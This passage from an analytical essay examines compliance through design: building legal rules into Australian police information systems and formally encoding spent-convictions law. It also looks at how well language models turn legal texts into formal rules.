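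The critics also object to the power that designers gain. Turning a value such as fairness into a technical requirement involves many small decisions, and designers usually make them out of public view. Prifti and colleagues describe engineers who built digital twins, virtual copies of physical systems, to help plan wind farms. The engineers reduced everything people cared about in the landscape to a single category, "visual impact", and planners then based their decisions on that model. People affected by such a choice may have had no part in it and may not know who is responsible. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports a further worry, that companies can use techniques such as differential privacy to avoid outside inspection of their design decisions.

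Compliance through design answers half of this objection. It would make the designers' choices visible and name the people responsible, but it leaves open who has the right to choose. In the bank example the managers choose, and the survey describes the process as embedding a response "elected by the particular institution". This may be acceptable for a bank, which has a regulator and competitors its customers can turn to. A police force that chose between a strict and a lenient reading of a privacy statute in the same way would be setting the limits of its own power. Casanovas and colleagues recognise that putting rights into practice raises questions of authority and democratic policy, but they do not settle them.

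They respond least to the objection that people lose contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test. Someone affected by a decision that relies on AI should be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and the system's provider should not control what they may review. Under this test, the customer without a phone could take her case to a reviewer who can see the bank's rule and the managers' reasons for it, and can order the bank to open the account.

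The 2017 papers call for external controls and for a model containing "protections, rights and duties". That description could include an appeal body, but the papers do not specify one, or any deadline or remedy. Prifti and colleagues collect more definite proposals from the literature, including public bodies that check how a system's design reflects legal principles, outside auditors, and trials in which affected groups can comment on a design before its release. Compliance through design could include all of these, and would be a stronger idea if it required them.

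### From police data to AI

After the Data to Decisions CRC closed, Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi extended the idea to connected devices and AI. By 2022 they were describing compliance through design as always semi-automated, because people have to interpret the rules beforehand and check the results afterwards. They had also accepted that compliance may be partial. When a system can't satisfy every rule, someone has to set a threshold for how much compliance is enough.

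Casanovas, in *Building a Smart Legal Ecosystem for Industry 5.0* (2024), applies this thinking to factories. His example is OPTIMAI, an EU project that ran from 2021 to 2023 and used sensors and AI to find defects early in production. Some workers wore smart glasses that captured their surroundings and overlaid digital information on what they saw. Recordings from such glasses can help a worker recalibrate a machine, but an employer might also use them to measure how fast each person works.

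Casanovas proposes two ways of regulating such a system and wants designers to combine them. In "inside-out" regulation, lawyers and engineers start from the individual components and work out which rules apply to each. The glasses, the data store and the defect-detection software might each have different rules. "Middle-out" regulation covers arrangements between state command and private agreement, such as rules that a regulator and an industry write together, or self-regulation under outside supervision. The legal quadrant supplies the sources of rules for both. He argues that the resulting "smart legal ecosystem" will be stable only if the people who work within it accept it.

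The OPTIMAI team wrote ethical and legal requirements into the design and assessed the effects on privacy and society. These steps are sensible and more concrete than anything in the 2017 papers. But the pilots had industrial goals. One pilot measured overall equipment effectiveness, which combines a machine's availability, performance and output quality, so a good score would not show that the workers' rights were any safer.

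Casanovas mentions the EU's AI Act only as "upcoming", although it entered into force in August 2024. Some of the newest work on the Act returns to compliance by design. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) sets out how an algorithm should behave to steer an AI system towards compliance throughout the system's life, even as the law and the data change. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) aims to turn the Act's technical requirements into automated checks that leave an auditable trail.

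The bank's problem arises with any program of this kind. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A program can test for that only after someone has picked a figure, such as 95 or 99 per cent, and whoever picks it decides how many wrong results other people must live with.

Under the Act, much of this work falls to the organisations that write technical standards. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards as its "softer belly", and argues that this threatens the Act's substance and legitimacy. Prifti and colleagues note that companies can use their expertise in standards work to advance their own interests. In the quadrant's terms, soft law would then determine what the hard law means in practice, and a team that modelled only the text of the Act would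 miss the important choices made in the standards.

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act for treating AI systems as products when they are often parts of a bureaucratic process. Compliance through design is better suited to treating them as parts of a process. A police force that buys a certified system still has to decide who may overrule its results, because certifying the product doesn't settle that.

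## How were legal rules to be built into police systems, and what was tested?

The Data to Decisions CRC's lawyers and computer scientists wanted to build legal rules into the Integrated Law Enforcement platform, which the CRC was designing for police investigations. They explained the idea using the search of a suspect's premises as an example. In 2019 they ran a narrower test, applying a formal model of the federal law on spent convictions to a few examples.

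### One portal for an investigation

Australia's federal, state and territory agencies keep police records in separate systems. *An Architecture for Establishing Legal Semantic Workflows* (Stumptner, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) proposed connecting these systems without moving all the records into one database. An investigator would use a single portal to search. The platform would pass the query to the agencies' systems, and each would respond under its own access rules.

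The platform's graph links people, organisations, vehicles, phone calls and documents. The semantic model behind it has about 140 kinds of thing and 400 kinds of relationship. The platform keeps user-confirmed links separate from those that software has only inferred. Every item, even a single link between two people, carries metadata on where it came from, when and how the police acquired it, and who may see it. An officer might therefore see that a suspect owns a car but not who told the police about it.

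The last component is a library of workflow templates. Each template sets out the steps of a common task, such as getting approval for an expense, and the software fills in the details from the investigation.

### A search of premises

Suppose an officer of the Australian Federal Police wants to search a suspect's house. Under section 3E of the Crimes Act 1914, the officer must satisfy an "issuing officer", on oath or affirmation, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect that evidence is in the house or will be there within 72 hours. The warrant must then describe the offence, the premises and the kinds of evidence the police may look for. On the platform, the search would go roughly like this:

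1. The officer adds the search to the investigation plan, and the semantic model shows that it needs a warrant.
2. The system gathers relevant records, such as the owner's criminal history, registered firearms and earlier warrant applications, and drafts the request.
3. The officer swears or affirms the application, and the system sends it to the issuing officer. Other workflows seek approval for the cost and help plan the search.
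4. When all the approvals have arrived, the system tells the officer that the search can go ahead.
5. The officer enters any evidence, and the system links it to the warrant and to the line of inquiry that produced it.

The link in the fifth step then limits later use. Police generally may not use information obtained under a warrant for one investigation in another, but a detective who finds it two years later may not know where it came from. The platform could check the warrant's terms before showing the information. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if someone has modelled those terms correctly and keeps the model up to date.

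Planning the search also creates a new privacy problem. To protect the officers, the system could look for other people at the address and for threats nearby, using electoral rolls, council rate bills and social media. The police could then end up with records on the neighbours, even if the search complied fully with its warrant. Stumptner and colleagues ask whether the police may keep these details for future investigations, but don't answer.

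The officer must vouch for the application and the issuing officer must decide on it, so the process is only partly automated. The system also hands a task back to the investigator when another organisation wants more information or refuses to cooperate, so the designers don't have to model every exception. Mayer and colleagues think this approach is good enough for police work as long as a log records every action and response.

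Mayer and colleagues had no solution for conflicts between agencies' rules. For example, one state might let its police share a record freely, while another requires a senior officer to approve each use. Software can detect the conflict, but it can't decide which rule should prevail unless a law or an agreement has ranked them. The Australian Constitution ranks federal law above inconsistent state law, but this doesn't help with a conflict between two states. They also left for later how to enforce one agency's conditions once another agency has the data.

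In August 2017 the workflow component had not yet been built in software, and no end users had tested the system. By December Mayer and colleagues had an implementation that ran on a standard workflow engine, but they reported no trial. The premises search therefore illustrates the design but is not evidence that it works.

### Checking the search with Regorous

A workflow template may itself contain a mistake, such as a path that skips the warrant. Regorous, the checking program from Governatori's team, is meant to find such mistakes before anyone uses the template. It steps through each trace, or possible run, and compares the obligations at each task with the effects of the tasks so far. A new effect replaces any earlier one it contradicts, as Governatori explains in *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*.

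The premises search can serve as an example, although Governatori does not use it. The example uses a single rule, *search* ⇒ [O] *warrant*, where [O] marks an obligation. The rule means that the police must hold a warrant when they search, assuming they have no other lawful basis for entering, such as the occupier's consent.

| Trace | What is true at the search | Obligation in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
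| Apply, obtain warrant, search | Application made, warrant held, search under way | Hold a warrant | Fulfilled |
| Apply, search | Application made, search under way | Hold a warrant | Violated |

A template that allows both traces is only weakly compliant, because the second trace fails to comply. If the designer removes that trace, the template becomes compliant. Weak compliance is of little use here, because it means only that officers could follow the template without breaking the law, not that they would.

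Before a check begins, the modeller must also make a legal judgement about whether a remedy makes up for a breach. Regorous represents compensation as a chain of obligations, each of which comes into force if the one before it is violated. A contract, for example, might require a customer to pay on time or, failing that, to pay interest. A modeller could write a similar chain for the search, requiring the police to hold a warrant or, failing that, to keep the evidence out of court. If officers then searched without a warrant and kept the evidence out of court, the program would mark the violation as compensated and pass the trace, even though the police had entered someone's home unlawfully.

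Checking every trace can also take a very long time. Ten tasks that can be done in any order give more than 3.6 million traces, and no known method is fast in every case. Governatori writes that this limit hardly mattered in pilot projects in banking, insurance, telecommunications and building, but he lists no police pilot.

### Why criminal history checks became the test

In 2017 Mayer and colleagues chose police and court history checks for a trial because such checks were "non-conflictive and non-intrusive". An employer or a volunteer organisation requests the check, and the person being checked must consent unless it is for security or law enforcement. This made checks a sensible place to start, but an easier test than a secret investigation would have been.

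The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission also had a practical need. It runs the national checking service used by 244 accredited agencies and bodies. In 2016–17 the service processed 4.75 million checks and referred 1.42 million of them to police agencies, whose staff had to decide what they could disclose. Casanovas and Hashmi, with de Koker, Governatori and others, attribute this workload to the complexity of the law and the differences between jurisdictions in their June 2019 final report on spent convictions.

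Under federal law, a conviction can become spent after ten years, or five if the court dealt with the offender as a minor, provided any prison sentence was no longer than 30 months. In New South Wales, the limit on the prison sentence is six months. Suppose a court there sentenced someone to a year in prison for theft. The conviction can never become spent under state law, but after ten years without reoffending, the person generally need not disclose it to a federal agency. Exceptions allow disclosure for certain jobs, such as teaching and police work.

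Victoria had no statute on spent convictions in 2019, and its police followed an informal practice based broadly on the federal scheme. The *Spent Convictions Bill 2020 Explanatory Memorandum* (2020) sets out a scheme under which convictions become spent automatically or on application. The bill became law, and an official *Review of the Spent Convictions Act 2021* has followed. Any national model from 2019 would therefore need new rules for Victoria.

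The project's lawyers disagreed even about the federal statute. Jeff Barnes thought that it "appears to be well drafted", while Danuta Mendelson called the scheme "messy, problematically drafted". The team listed nineteen specific points of interpretation. Barnes thought the hardest problems were those that appear only when unusual facts arise, because a modeller can't easily prepare for them.

### How the team formalised the rules

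Governatori encoded most of Part VIIC of the Crimes Act in Turnip, a language and reasoning program from Data61. Turnip uses defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations and permissions and lets one rule override another. One of the rules reads, in slightly simplified form:

*Conviction* & *imprisonment term* ≤ 30 months & *waiting period ended* ⇒ *spent conviction*.

The team's sample case concerned Person A, whom the Australian Federal Police were considering as a management consultant. Person A had two convictions for insider trading from 1998 and had received a two-year good behaviour bond. The analysis had three steps:

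1. Is there a conviction? Yes.
2. Is it spent? Yes. The conviction dates from 10 August 1998, so the ten-year waiting period ended in August 2008. The bond suggests that the limit on prison sentences was not an obstacle.
3. Does an exclusion apply? Yes. Section 85ZZH allows disclosure to the federal police when they are assessing a possible consultant.

The police may therefore learn of the conviction although it is spent. A program that only counted years would have hidden it.

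Turnip handles such exclusions by ranking the rules. In Governatori's example, a person with a pardon normally need not disclose the old conviction, but an exclusion for bodies that lawfully screen people who want to work with children overrides this protection. The encoded exclusion seems to go further than the statute. Under section 85ZZGB, the protections "do not apply" to such a disclosure, whereas the encoded rule makes disclosure obligatory. Removing a protection does not by itself create an obligation, which would have to come from another law. The encoding would impose a duty to disclose on everyone who sought to work with children.

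Governatori left out the division on complaints to the Information Commissioner because it deals with procedure rather than the effects of a conviction. The omission was reasonable in a small test, but a working system would need the division because it lets people challenge an unlawful disclosure.

In a separate part of the proof of concept, Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel and Jorge González-Conejero built a web portal for searching legal documents about spent convictions. They also published 884 Australian acts as a dataset. The portal could help an official find the relevant law, but it did not automate the decision on whether to disclose a record.

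### Three cases for the judges

The team concluded that the rules could handle at least some of the simplest and most common cases. They wrote three problems of varying difficulty and gave them to three judges. The judges agreed with the solution to the simplest problem but wanted much more information before deciding the other two.

The agreement is weak evidence for the model. In the first problem, apparently the simplest, an official refuses to renew a tax agent's registration because she has criticised the tax office. She has no conviction, so the case does not test the waiting period, the limit on prison sentences or the exclusions.

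The second problem, a better test, concerns a man found guilty of people smuggling on 2 January 2010 who applies to become a migration agent on 1 January 2019 without mentioning the conviction. The authority rejects him as not "fit and proper", and he appeals. Under the rules, the conviction was clearly not spent when he applied, because ten years had not passed. But the team asked the judges who would win the appeal, which also depends on his character and conduct.

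The dates pose a further difficulty because the encoding counts the years up to "the date when the current case is dealt with". If the tribunal heard the appeal after 2 January 2020, the program could treat the conviction as spent, although it was not spent on the day he applied. A modeller would have to decide which date matters for each legal question.

The team had expected the judges to want more information, and accepted that judicial reasoning can't simply be reduced to rules. But an official handling a history check only has to decide whether to release a record, which is a narrower question than a judge faces. A more useful test would have given the program and experienced officials the same few hundred past checks, then compared their answers and the time they took. The 2019 report gives no error rate or estimate of time saved.

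Casanovas and colleagues say their research could inform the design of a semi-automated system. The system's success would depend on access to real data, current procedures and the officials who do the work. The formal model covered only federal law, although differences between jurisdictions had created much of the workload.

Even that law changed during the project. Lower courts had held that a tribunal reviewing an agency's decision could consider spent convictions even when the agency was barred from doing so. On 15 May 2019, six weeks before the team finished its report, the High Court rejected this view in *Frugtniet v Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. A system built on the earlier rulings would have applied the wrong rule until someone updated it.

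### Can language models write the rules?

Writing formal rules by hand is slow. Experience from large projects suggests that a skilled coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day, according to *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* by Horner, Mateis and colleagues, including Governatori (2025). They tested whether language models could do the work, using 22 excerpts on complaints from the Australian telecommunications code, and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts.

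One of the best results came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Horner and colleagues had trained further on 44 other excerpts. It produced 45 rules, of which 36 (80 per cent) fully matched an expert rule, but it found only 69 per cent of the expert rules. A reviewer without the expert version would have to go back through the law to find the missing 16. When the ordinary GPT-4o was given all the excerpts at once, a slightly higher share of its rules matched (29 of 36), but it found only 56 per cent of the expert rules. Horner and colleagues did not measure how much time the models saved.

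Some errors would have stopped the rules from working together. One clause lets a supplier close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for this condition but did not use it when they encoded the other clauses, so the rule could never take effect. Horner and colleagues also left out the ranking of rules, because their excerpts rarely needed it. The spent convictions law depends on such a ranking, since its exclusions override its protections.

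Matching an expert's rules is an imperfect measure. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of only 3 per cent of the rules. After they settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent. In the telecommunications test, the experts missed a provision on urgent complaints, and some models lost marks for including it.

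GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, but newer ones still produce conflicting interpretations of the law. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine frontier models formalise ten provisions of EU law, then used a logic solver to find sets of facts for which two versions gave different results. Even versions with very similar structures gave different results in many cases. The versions were evenly split on whether the AI Act bans a system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, which legal commentators also dispute.

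A better model can't settle this question, because the disagreement is about the law itself. But the method could help with the interpretive work that compliance through design requires. Vernie and Grabmair turn selected disagreements into short factual scenarios, so that a lawyer can choose between two readings before anyone uses the code. Encoding the exclusion for work with children a second time might have revealed the step from allowing disclosure to requiring it.

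Other recent work also keeps people or formal checks in the process. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model drafts rules from the EU's data protection regulation, legal experts check their content, and programming specialists check the code. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) addresses models' tendency to add assumptions that are not in the law, and tests automated checks on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. Language models can therefore make the first draft much less work, but some of that work moves from writing rules to reviewing them.

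Replacing the formal rules entirely with a language model would be riskier for spent convictions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies chains of exceptions as a weak point when frontier models evaluate rules, and proposes instead that a model write the rules and a formal system apply them.

None of this shows whether the finished rules give the right answers in practice. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found that none of the earlier studies it compares had tested such rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed. The Australian commission's referred checks could provide such records, but officials would first have to review a sample because some of the original decisions may have been wrong.
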